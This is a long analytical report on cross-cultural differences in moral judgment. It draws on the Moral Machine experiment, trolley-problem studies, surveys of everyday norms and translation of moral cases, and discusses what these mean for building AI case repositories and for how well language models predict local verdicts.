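In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues asked 25 hospital employees in Tehran to rate American stories on topics such as lying, temptation and compassion. Four psychiatrists had first removed the stories that seemed culturally incompatible with Iran, which were only four of the 150. This suggests that most of the situations made sense there, at least to educated people in the capital.

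The title of Yazdanpanah and colleagues' paper claims more than their analysis supports. They compared which ratings went together in Iran and in the United States. In both countries, people who thought an action broke social norms also tended to find it inappropriate, and the same three factors (norm violation, intention and social emotion) lay behind most of the ratings. But Iranians and Americans could share this pattern and still disagree about which actions break the norms. A developer who wants to know whether people in Tehran share an American verdict needs the average rating of each story in both countries, and the study doesn't compare those averages.

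### Whose judgments do the models match?

Santy and colleagues also correlated the volunteers' ratings with the answers of two AI models. Delphi, which was trained partly on Social Chemistry 101, had a correlation of 0.61 with volunteers from English-speaking countries and 0.41 with those from Latin America. GPT-4's correlations were 0.74 and 0.47, and it matched volunteers from the Confucian region as well as it matched those from English-speaking countries. These results are for the models of 2023 and are based on the same limited data.

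Farid and colleagues tested 13 newer open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, against the majority verdicts in UniMoral. They scored the models with F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. The average was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The Hindi score is too low to be explained only by the models sharing English speakers' morals and rejecting those of Hindi speakers. A model that always picks the same one of two options scores about 0.33 when the correct answers are evenly split, so the models may not have responded to the content of the Hindi cases at all. All 13 models have 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the largest commercial models may do better.

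Much more human data now exists for everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average rating. The scenarios concern manners more than hard moral cases, but they test whether a model can predict how judgments differ between societies.

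The models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 across scenarios, although they did better on kissing and flirting. A developer who asked one of these models how Kenyans would judge a case, instead of asking Kenyans, would probably get an answer too close to other societies' judgments.

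Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios with no society named. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own predictions for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But the default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey ratings. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model, in how closely its survey ratings matched the default ones.

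## What did the Moral Machine experiment find about differences between countries?

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Its makers collected enough answers to compare 130 countries, far more than any study of everyday dilemmas has covered. Players in nearly all of these countries leaned the same way on the same features, differing mainly in how strongly. The accidents are very unlike the questions people bring to a chatbot, so the results are more useful for learning how to compare countries than for predicting what chatbot users would think.

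### How the game worked

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe a website they launched in June 2016. Players saw drawings of two possible outcomes of an accident and clicked on one to answer "What should the self-driving car do?" In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Players were therefore judging what a machine should do, and they might judge a human driver differently.

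The accidents varied nine features. Six described the victims: humans or pets, more or fewer, young or old, female or male, fit or overweight, and of high or low social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 accidents. Twelve tested the victims' features, two for each, while the computer set the other three features at random. The last accident was entirely random. The program could generate about 26 million accidents, not counting the entirely random ones.

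The site was at first only in English. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the researchers added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reported that news of the game spread by word of mouth and through popular YouTubers. In total, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

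People all over the world judged the situations, but researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and France chose the 20 characters and nine features that a program combined to create them. The only animals were a dog and a cat. PBS, the American public broadcaster, quoted Preeti Adhikary of the AI company Fusemachines, who pointed out that cows are sacred in a few Asian countries. A player in Nepal, for example, had no way to say how much a cow's life matters compared with a person's.

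### Measuring the weight of one feature

The main measure is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is how much one feature changes the probability of a choice, averaged over all other features. For age it is

AMCE = average of [P(spare the young) − P(spare the old)],

where the average runs over all combinations of the other features.

Suppose the only other feature is whether the young people cross legally, which they do in half of the accidents. Players spare the young people 85% of the time when they cross legally and 65% of the time when they jaywalk, and spare the old people the rest of the time. The differences are 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the AMCE is their average, 0.50.

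Awad and colleagues found a worldwide AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young, which is the probability of sparing the young minus the probability of sparing the old. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the share of choices that spare the young is (1 + 0.49) / 2, or about 75%, not 49%. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets (an AMCE of 0.58), more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who crossed legally and people of high status, here meaning executives rather than the homeless. They had weaker preferences for fit people, women and pedestrians. The preference for staying on course had an AMCE of only 0.06, or a split of 53% to 47%. In comparisons of single characters, players were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

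The size of an AMCE depends partly on which cases the researchers include. The team later added a few accidents with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, even if nobody's opinions changed. An AMCE from the Moral Machine therefore can't be compared directly with one from an experiment with a different mix of cases.

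The worldwide figures also give more weight to countries with more players, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Researchers still use these averages as a human standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, measures how far each model's nine AMCEs are from the worldwide ones. A model could be close to the worldwide values and still be far from those of players in Japan.

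### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 players and calculated nine AMCEs for each. They then converted these to standard scores. If *x* is a country's AMCE for some feature, μ the average for all countries and σ the standard deviation, the score is

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ.

Without this step, the features that vary most between countries would dominate the comparison. A clustering program then began with each country in its own group and repeatedly merged the groups that were closest on the nine scores.

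This produced three large clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Scandinavian and other Protestant countries form one branch within it, and English-speaking countries another.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, along with France and some places with French influence.

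The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Western countries were the most inclined to let the car stay on course. All three clusters gave similar weight to pedestrians and to people crossing legally.

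These groups only partly match familiar cultural regions. The researchers also divided the countries into nine groups and compared them with the nine regions of a well-known map of cultural values. If each group is named after the region that most of its members belong to, about 59% of the countries are in a group named after their own region. This is much better than chance, but some of the groupings are odd. Vietnam is grouped with the United States and Britain, Brazil with Poland and Russia, and Sri Lanka with Switzerland and Germany.

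Countries in the same cluster can also differ sharply. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reported that Japan ranked first in the world for sparing pedestrians over passengers, while China ranked 116th. China ranked 9th for sparing people who cross legally, and India ranked 97th.

### What goes with the differences

Awad and colleagues compared the countries' preferences with other national statistics. The table shows the correlation between the countries' rankings on each pair of measures.

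| National measure | Moral Machine measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 |
| Income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 |
| Income inequality | Sparing people of high status | 0.41 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 |
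| Cultural distance from the US | Difference from US preferences | 0.49 |

Some of these links have plausible explanations. People in collectivist cultures, which stress respect for older members of the community, gave less priority to the young. Where governments enforce rules less reliably, players may be used to jaywalking and see less reason to punish it. Players in nearly all countries favoured women, so the link with women's health means that players in the countries that treat women best treated the sexes most unequally in the game, as Scientific American noted.

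The last row compares whole cultures. Researchers had already estimated each country's cultural distance from the United States using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Countries further from the US on that measure also tended to have Moral Machine preferences that differed more from those of the US. The correlation was 0.49, which matches the figure for the age effect only by coincidence. Squaring the correlation gives 0.24, so cultural distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank. A builder who used cultural distance to guess a country's preferences would often guess wrong.

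Translation is unlikely to explain the clusters, even though people played the game in ten languages. The game was mostly pictures, and players saw a written description of an accident only if they clicked a button. When the researchers kept only decisions made without the description, nearly the same clusters appeared. The main exceptions were some of the countries linked to France. Few moral cases can be presented with so few words. A drawing of the mother and the spare room, for example, would leave out almost everything that matters.

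### Differences of strength and differences of direction

On age, status and number of lives, countries shared the same preferences and differed only in how strongly they held them. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, checked the public data and found that players in all 130 countries favoured the young, people of high status and the larger group. Japan had the weakest preference for the larger group, with an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.374, which means that its players still spared the larger group in about 69% of choices.

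A few countries might reverse some of the weaker preferences. Awad and colleagues write that players preferred to spare women "in nearly all countries", which suggests some exceptions, but they don't name them. Their country plots also come close to zero for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The preference for staying on course could also reverse in some countries because its worldwide effect is so small. The plots show every country on the same side for fitness, legal crossing, and humans over pets.

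Rescaled scores hide this agreement. A standard score is negative for any country below the average, so a country can score −2 on sparing the young while most of its players spare them. The Moral Machine website uses another scale, on which the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE).

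On this scale Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives, which looks like indifference.

The effect is just as large for age. The highest AMCE behind the website's age scores is 0.585, and the lowest is about 0.32, calculated from Ng and Kasneci's checks. With these two values, the scores can be converted back into approximate choices.

| Country | Website score for sparing the young | Estimated AMCE | Estimated share of choices sparing the young |
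|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |

China and Mexico look like near opposites in the first column, but their actual choices differ by only about eight percentage points. This contrast can lead to mistakes. For example, Deng, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that Chinese people were likely to spare the old over the young, but Chinese players spared the young about two-thirds of the time. She also wrote that they would rather hit pedestrians than endanger passengers. A low rank alone doesn't prove this, but it could be true, since China ranked second to last on sparing pedestrians and some countries are close to zero on this feature.

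Even when two countries share the same preferences, differences in strength can lead to opposite verdicts in a case where those preferences conflict. For example, players in both countries might prefer to save more people and to save the young, but have to choose between one child and three elderly people. Assuming for simplicity that the effects can be added up, most players would save the three elderly people in a country where the AMCE is 0.55 for number and 0.35 for age, but would save the child in a country where it is 0.40 for number and 0.50 for age. The cases people find hard often involve such conflicts, so a repository could contain verdicts that most people in a country reject, even if they share all the values behind it.

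### Who played, and how many

Players chose to take part, and they weren't typical of their countries. Among those who answered a demographic survey, about 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. People without internet access couldn't play.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the links with national statistics would be unlikely if players' choices reflected nothing about their countries. In the survey data, a player's age, gender, education, income, politics and religion had only small effects and never reversed a preference. The researchers also reweighted the American players to match the US population on age, gender, income and education, and only the small preference for pedestrians changed much. They also argue that their players resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars early.

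The reweighting is reassuring about the features it covers, but it assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays an online game about car crashes thinks like other women of her age, income and education. The researchers also did it only for the United States. The gap between players and everyone else could well be larger in a poor country, because fewer people there have internet access. The argument about early buyers doesn't apply to a chatbot whose users include people with no interest in self-driving cars.

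The number of players is a separate problem. It ranged from 101 in the smallest country sample to 448,125 in the largest. If 101 people each play one session, they judge 202 accidents that test age. With about 75% of choices favouring the young, the 95% margin of error for the AMCE is

±1.96 × 2 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 202) ≈ ±0.12.

The margin therefore spans 0.24, almost as much as the whole gap between the lowest and highest countries on the website's age scale. For the largest sample, the margin is about ±0.002. Ng and Kasneci found the two highest age effects in Guernsey and Réunion, both small territories. People there may really care more about the young, but small samples also tend to produce extreme results. Rankings and clusters that treat all 130 countries alike are least reliable for places with few players.

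### No option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the experiment makes people look more willing to discriminate than they are, because players had to choose one group over the other. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain separate questions about how to program self-driving cars. For example, when participants had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, 87.7% chose to save women. When other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of lives.

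Awad and colleagues published a reply alongside Bigman and Gray's comment. They objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although a car that treats everyone equally could just as well be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a less attractive wording for equality in a second study, which asked whether cars should decide whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 points. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender. A small majority (53.1%) now preferred to save people who were crossing legally.

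The reply also included new data from the Moral Machine. After a session, players could set a slider for each feature to show how much it should matter, with the middle position meaning that it shouldn't matter. Among 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, but not for species, number of lives, age or legal crossing. The slider settings clearly contradicted choices in the game only for social status. Players had favoured executives over homeless people in the game, but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

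The sliders are weaker evidence than they look, because each one started at an estimate of the player's preference from the game, and people often leave a slider near its starting point. The players had also just spent 13 rounds choosing whom to kill. The two sides agree that the forced choices are a poor guide to what people want on status, but they disagree about age, where the way of asking makes a large difference. At most about 20% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to favour children when they could choose equality, whereas American players in the game spared the young about 74% of the time. That gap is several times larger than the one between China and Mexico.

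An AMCE of 0.35 could come from a population in which everyone spares the young in about two-thirds of cases, or from one in which 35% of people always spare the young and the other 65% ignore age. The AMCE doesn't reveal that a large majority in the second population favors equal treatment. The weaker age effect in the Eastern cluster could therefore reflect respect for elders, as Awad and colleagues suggest, or a more common belief that age shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray asked only Americans and Britons, so their results can't settle this.

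### The German rules

Germany had already taken a position on these questions. In 2016, its transport minister appointed an ethics commission of legal scholars, scientists, and industry and church representatives, which published 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The government adopted a plan to implement them in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The rules for unavoidable accidents forbid any distinction between people by "age, gender, physical or mental constitution", according to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre.

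The Moral Machine's players would agree with some of the commission's rules. One puts human life above animal life, which matches the strongest preference in the game. The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But its ban on distinctions by age conflicts with the choices of players in all 130 countries, including Germany. Awad and colleagues warn that a government with such a rule would have to explain it, and could face a strong backlash when a car following the rule kills a child, but they don't conclude that the commission was wrong.

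Bigman and Gray's results make the conflict look less serious. A German could prefer, if forced to choose, that the child survive and still not want the state to let carmakers rank people by age. The commission was making a rule for everyone, while each player was choosing who would die in a particular crash. People building a case repository also have to choose whether to ask which outcome is better or what the AI should be allowed to take into account, because the two questions can have different answers. If they treat answers to the first as answers to the second, they may produce a system that their own raters would reject.

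### Unrealistic accidents

Some critics think the accidents are too artificial to be useful. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, told Scientific American that they were barely plausible, since they require a car to lose its brakes at high speed in an area full of pedestrians. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who studies the ethics of technology, considered it a fatal flaw that the game specifies exactly who will die, because neither drivers nor cars can be certain of this in a real accident.

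Patrick Lin, a philosopher who was not involved in the study, defended it by arguing that most scientific experiments are artificial too. Drivers do occasionally have to choose whom to endanger. In 2014, a truck driver whose brakes failed on a hill in Ithaca, New York, had to steer towards either construction workers or a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died. Lin also argues that a milder version of this choice arises many times a day, because small decisions about a car's speed and distance shift risk from one person to another.

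Lin's defence works better for cars than for a general case repository. Simplifying a case makes it easier to measure the effect of the victims' age or number, but it also removes the facts on which cultures may differ most. The victims in the game are strangers to the player. Awad and colleagues left out family ties, and say their earlier work found that such ties had no strong effect. Even if that is true of car crashes, it is unlikely to hold in everyday life. To judge whether it is acceptable to refuse a woman a spare room, for example, people would need to know whether she is their mother.

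### Lessons for case repositories

The results don't give builders verdicts for other kinds of cases. Players in the Eastern cluster gave somewhat less priority to the young, but that doesn't show that a user in Seoul thinks a daughter must take in her mother. The clusters are also too coarse to define local repositories, since one of them includes both Japan and Saudi Arabia.

The Moral Machine's method is more useful because it can measure how much each feature of a case matters to ordinary people in different countries. In the legal repository described earlier, Feng and colleagues instead asked experts which features mattered and had GPT-4 vary them. For the mother's case, a builder could randomly vary whether she is seriously ill, whether she can pay for help, and whether another child lives nearby, and ask people to judge the refusal. Each verdict would provide information about all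 three features.

This would take far fewer people than the Moral Machine's millions of players. To measure the effect of one feature to within about ±0.05, a builder needs roughly 1,540 verdicts per country, which about 120 people could supply by judging 13 versions each. In practice the builder would need somewhat more, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, and many more to measure how features interact. With so few people, the builder could recruit a sample that resembles the country's population, which the Moral Machine's makers couldn't do. The builder should also let people answer that a feature ought to make no difference, and should ask local people beforehand which features to vary. Otherwise the experiment might precisely measure the effect of the mother's income in a place where people mainly care whether the person refusing her is the eldest son.

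## Do people in different societies disagree as much about other kinds of cases?

In most cases researchers have tested, people in different societies agree about which acts are worse than others. They disagree more often about whether an act is bad enough to count as wrong, and some of the clearest disagreements concern family, sex and outsiders. People in some societies also base their judgments on different facts, a difference most surveys can't detect.

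### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, which replaced the self-driving cars with the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one life to save several. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 players, with at least 200 from each country. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five workers, and players choose what a man in blue should do in three versions of the story:

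- In Switch, he can divert the boxcar to another track, where it will kill one worker.
- In Loop, he can also divert it, but it will reach the five anyway unless the body of the one worker stops it.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large man in front of it, whose body will stop it.

The death is a side effect in Switch and a means of saving the five in Footbridge, which also requires physical force. Loop falls in between. On average, 81% of a country's players chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project in 19 countries found two possible exceptions, where people seemed to favor the sacrifice more in Loop than in Switch, but the samples there were small (a median of 39 people per story) and the differences were not statistically significant.

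The levels of approval varied much more than the order. Players in the United States were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person, while those in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Many earlier studies compared these countries, so they probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

People in different countries can rank the cases in the same order and still give opposite verdicts on one of them. Average support for pushing the man in Footbridge is 51%, and countries vary widely around that figure, so a majority must favour pushing him in some countries and oppose it in others.

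The differences in level of approval seem to be related to *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. In the 23 countries with data, its correlation with approval of the sacrifice was between 0.56 and 0.67. Awad and colleagues suggest that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person for five, and that a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. This is plausible, but the evidence for such distrust comes only from Western societies with high mobility. If the explanation is right, people's verdicts may partly reflect which views they can safely express.

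Bago and colleagues (2022) tested what drives these judgments by varying whether the man has to use physical force and whether the death is a means or a side effect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people in all 45 countries in that study were more willing to sacrifice someone in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma. Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the West, physical force mattered more when the death was a means, but the evidence was inconclusive elsewhere. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016), a smaller study of 659 people, found that Russians and English speakers both judged harm through physical contact to be worse than harm without it.

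Awad and colleagues think basic features of human thought explain the universal order better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. Their players are also a poor test of it, since all of them had found the same website and about a third were young, college-educated men.

Studies of more isolated communities have mixed results. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, had a weaker preference than Canadians for judgments that serve the greater good. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of sacrifices for the greater good among a farming population in Nicaragua. A developer therefore couldn't predict a community's verdict just from knowing that it was small, rural and close-knit.

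### Everyday conduct in 90 societies

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether they behaved badly at a funeral than to ask about a runaway boxcar. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 90 societies that covers this kind of everyday conduct. An average of 54 people in each society rated each scenario on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". Researchers later used the survey to test GPT-5 and other models.

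The ratings depended far more on the situation than on the society. People almost everywhere frown on laughing out loud in a library and on kissing in a job interview. They also agree about why. Some participants said whether a critic would mainly find each behaviour vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Answers from societies with more and less individualistic values correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reached a similar conclusion about more contentious moral questions in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil.

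Societies differ in how much weight they give to these concerns. To measure this, Eriksson and colleagues used nine short dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. People in societies with individualistic morality tend to put avoiding harm before loyalty, authority and purity. The average scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each additional point went with everyday ratings that were 0.28 higher, so the predicted gap between the two countries is

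(1.3 + 1.9) × 0.28 ≈ 0.9,

or a little less than one step on the six-point scale. Swedes would be more permissive overall, and especially so about vulgar behaviour, but the gap would be smaller for inconsiderate behaviour.

This finding applies mainly to manners, so it seems to offer only limited support for a shared repository. The societies differ considerably on cases that set one concern against another, as the nine dilemmas do. Their scores on the dilemmas also correlated at 0.90 with how widely people accepted homosexuality, abortion and divorce. The case of the mother and the spare room seems closer to the dilemmas than to the question of whether to read a newspaper on a bus, because it concerns how much discomfort a person should accept for the sake of a parent.

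The survey probably also missed some large differences. To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the researchers left out the items about kissing when they surveyed people in Saudi Arabia, and the items about kissing and flirting in Kuwait. People in these countries may differ most from Swedes on the questions that were too sensitive to ask.

Norms also change over time within a society. In all 22 societies with comparable data from about 2000, people had become more accepting of crying, and in about four-fifths they had become stricter about flirting. Most changes were small, but a repository should record when people judged a case as well as where.

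### Who counts, and how much

Many moral questions depend on how much a person owes to different groups. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which university students from 41 cultural groups sorted 30 people, animals and other entities into four rings of moral concern. In a wide range of societies, students placed family and friends at the top and violent criminals at the bottom. But only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

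Several recent studies in China found much the same order. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, participants put family and close friends first, then fellow citizens and superiors, then foreigners and stigmatised groups, and excluded murderers. The gap between the inner and outer groups was smaller for participants who identified more strongly with humanity as a whole.

People also tend to judge distant wrongs less harshly. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* compared five small-scale societies with two large ones and found that people condemned a wrong less when it happened far away or long ago, or when local authorities approved of it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* found this pattern to be about equally strong in Seoul and Los Angeles, even though Koreans were more likely to explain wrongdoing by circumstances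 and Americans by character.

This shared habit could distort repository builders' comparisons. If people in Seoul and Los Angeles both judge a quarrel in Ohio, the Koreans may be more lenient only because Ohio is further away. They might judge the same quarrel set in Busan as harshly as the Americans judge the one in Ohio. None of the studies that asked people to re-judge American cases separated this effect from a difference in values.

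### Differences within a country

Only about half of the groups put foreigners above forests, but differences between countries seem to explain little of the disagreement between individuals. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of 7,443 students and nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people in 86 countries. At least 25% of participants valued nature over people outside their own group, and about 35% did the reverse. National characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned.

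Both results can be true, because a small shift in the average is enough to change a majority when opinion is almost evenly divided. Suppose that differences between countries account for a share ρ of all variation, that opinions within each country follow a bell curve, and that the average country is split 50 to 50. In a country one standard deviation above the average, the share of people on the more popular side is

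Φ(√(ρ / (1 − ρ))),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. With ρ = 0.05, this is about 59%, and in a country one standard deviation below the average it is 41%. The two countries would have opposite majority verdicts. Yet two people chosen at random from the same one of these countries would agree only 0.59² + 0.41² = 52% of the time, compared with 48% for one person from each.

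For the cultural values discussed earlier, about 20% of the variation was between countries. With ρ = 0.20, 69% of people in one country and 31% in the other would hold the same view. Two people would agree 57% of the time if they came from the same country and 43% of the time if they came from different ones. A developer could then learn more from nationality, but almost a third of the people in each country would still disagree with a verdict that follows their national majority.

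These calculations may understate the differences between countries. The 5% to 7% covers only the national characteristics that Law and colleagues analysed, and random errors in people's answers make the variation within countries look larger. Surveying students can also hide differences. *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study of 95 countries which found that higher education, but not wealth, makes people culturally more similar to Western nations. A survey of students in Lagos and Chicago could therefore find more agreement than a survey of their grandparents.

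Eriksson and colleagues found almost no difference in individualistic morality between the students and non-students in their survey. This is only partly reassuring, because they recruited many people through email, social media and survey companies, and the non-students they reached that way may also have been well educated. The average values they measured in each society did match those from nationally representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of 0.72 for views on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and 0.81 for religious belief.

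### Disagreement about which facts matter

Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked whether people in different societies give the same weight to a wrongdoer's intentions. Their 322 participants, from eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village, heard stories about acts such as theft and physical harm. In one story, a man takes another person's bag, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own.

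People in every society took intentions and mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but how much these mattered, and for which kinds of wrongs, varied greatly. Awad and colleagues, citing this line of research, write that the distinction between accidents and intentional wrongs disappears in some small-scale societies. Each society was represented by only about 30 people, so the exact size of the effect in any one place is uncertain.

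A repository could easily hide this kind of difference. Suppose it contains only the version in which the man takes the bag on purpose. People in Los Angeles and people in a society that gives little weight to intentions would both call the act wrong, so the builder would record agreement. The two groups would disagree only about the accidental version. Without that version, a system might treat an honest mistake like theft, which people in Los Angeles would find unfair.

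*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere sometimes judge only what a person did and what happened. An American driver, for example, has to pay a parking fine whether or not he saw the sign. Such judgments therefore don't show that some peoples fail to understand intentions.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, make a similar point about Madagascar. Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. The punishment can fall on innocent people, and the whole community is responsible for repairing the damage. But Malagasy people clearly understand the role of intention when they discuss other wrongs, and even incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are considering both blame and the more troubling issue of what incest would do to society. If a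 builder asked them only whether the act was "wrong", their answer would combine the two. Asking separately who is to blame and what people must do to repair the damage would distinguish these issues, and might show that Malagasy and American raters agree about the blame.

Rules about marrying first cousins show how a missing fact can make a case impossible to judge. Nichols (2026) writes in *Moral Learning* that such marriages are absolutely forbidden in parts of Korea and permitted in Saudi Arabia. In parts of south India, a person may marry the child of a mother's brother or a father's sister, but not the child of a mother's sister or a father's brother. If someone asks in English whether it's acceptable to marry "my cousin", a Korean and a Saudi can both answer, but a south Indian first needs to know which kind of cousin.

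Researchers can't discover a missing fact of this kind through an experiment like the Moral Machine, which uses a fixed list of features. They have to ask people what else they would want to know before judging.

### Four kinds of difference

The findings can be sorted into four kinds, each of which takes a different method to detect.

| Kind of difference | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
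| Same verdict, different strength | Most people disapprove of a vulgar act, but more strongly in some societies | Ratings on a scale from many local people |
| Opposite verdicts | Marrying a first cousin in Korea and in Saudi Arabia | Enough local verdicts on the same case to establish a majority |
| Different relevant facts | Whether taking someone's bag was an accident, or which kind of cousin someone wants to marry | Several versions of a case that differ in one fact, and questions about what is missing |
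| Situations that arise in only some societies | How a Malagasy community should repair the damage from incest that nobody intended | Cases collected from local people |

Whether a gap in approval is of the first or second kind depends on where it lies relative to 50%. A gap of 20 percentage points is a difference of strength if 90% of people approve in one country and 70% in the other, but it produces opposite verdicts if the figures are 60% and 40%. Datasets that keep only cases with overwhelming agreement, such as ETHICS, will therefore show few opposite verdicts, while datasets of hard cases will show more.

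Differences of strength are the most common kind in these studies, partly because of how researchers design the studies. A survey that gives everyone the same cases can find only the first two kinds of difference unless it also varies the facts, and it cannot find the fourth even then. Eriksson and colleagues took 12 of their 15 behaviours and all 10 situations from an older study. They asked their local collaborators to report any that were irrelevant in their society and let them suggest changes to the survey. This is a good way to remove questions that make no sense in a particular society, such as Benin, but a common list still has little room for questions that only people there would ask.

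## What changes when a moral case is put into another language?

Language models often change their verdict on a moral case when they read it, or reason about it, in another language. There is little evidence that the change brings the verdict closer to the views of people who speak that language. One of the largest reported gaps, between English and Hindi, probably comes mostly from models failing to give usable answers in Hindi.

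### Translation, adaptation and reasoning

A developer who wants to use the case of the mother and the spare room in Korea could have it translated, keeping every fact and changing only the words. A *cultural adaptation* would also change names, institutions and customs until the story could plausibly have happened in Seoul. Or the developer could leave the case in English and tell the model to reason about it in Korean. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can do so in a different language from the question.

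Experiments often change more than one of these things at once, which makes it hard to tell what affected the verdict. This also happens in ordinary use, since a person who writes to a chatbot in Korean changes the language of the case and may also change the language in which the model reasons.

### Replacing Amazon with Naver

Literal translation can leave a Korean or Indian reader with a story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant. To avoid this, Lee, Kwon and colleagues built MCLASH, a culturally adapted collection presented in *MET* (2026). They had a language model rewrite CLASH, an English collection of 345 long, high-stakes situations, for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Native speakers then corrected the results against a checklist. In Korean, for example, Amazon could become Naver or Kakao, two large Korean technology companies.

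When a situation seemed irrelevant to a culture, the researchers discussed it with the native speakers and sometimes dropped it. MCLASH has 1,852 situations across its six languages, about 10% fewer than the 2,070 it would have if each language included all 345.

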